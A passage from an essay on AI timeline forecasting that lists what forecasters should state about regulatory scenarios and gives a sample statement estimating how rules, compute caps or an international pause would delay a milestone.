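- the arrival dates in each scenario, including when the rule starts, how long it lasts and how well companies comply;
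- which existing laws, export controls and company commitments are already in the baseline;
- the median with and without policy, from the same model and the same technical assumptions;
- how far the result moves when each weight doubles;
- what events would change the weights, and how the author will score them.

Current forecasts meet some of these conditions. Lifland and colleagues stated in November that they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they gave no probability for one. In estimating the effect of a waiting period, Lifland specifies when the rule starts and which models it covers, but doesn't include the chance that Congress adopts it.

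For the example in this section, a short statement would be enough:

> Without new rules, the milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving by mid-2028. Allowing for new rules delays that date by about four months, to around the end of October 2028. This estimate assumes a 25 percent chance of a light rule, a 10 percent chance of a compute cap and a 5 percent chance of an international pause. Halving all three probabilities shortens the delay to two months, and doubling them lengthens it to eight. The forecast without new rules includes the export controls in force in December 2026. The probabilities will change if Congress passes a binding rule or the United States and China open talks on a pause.
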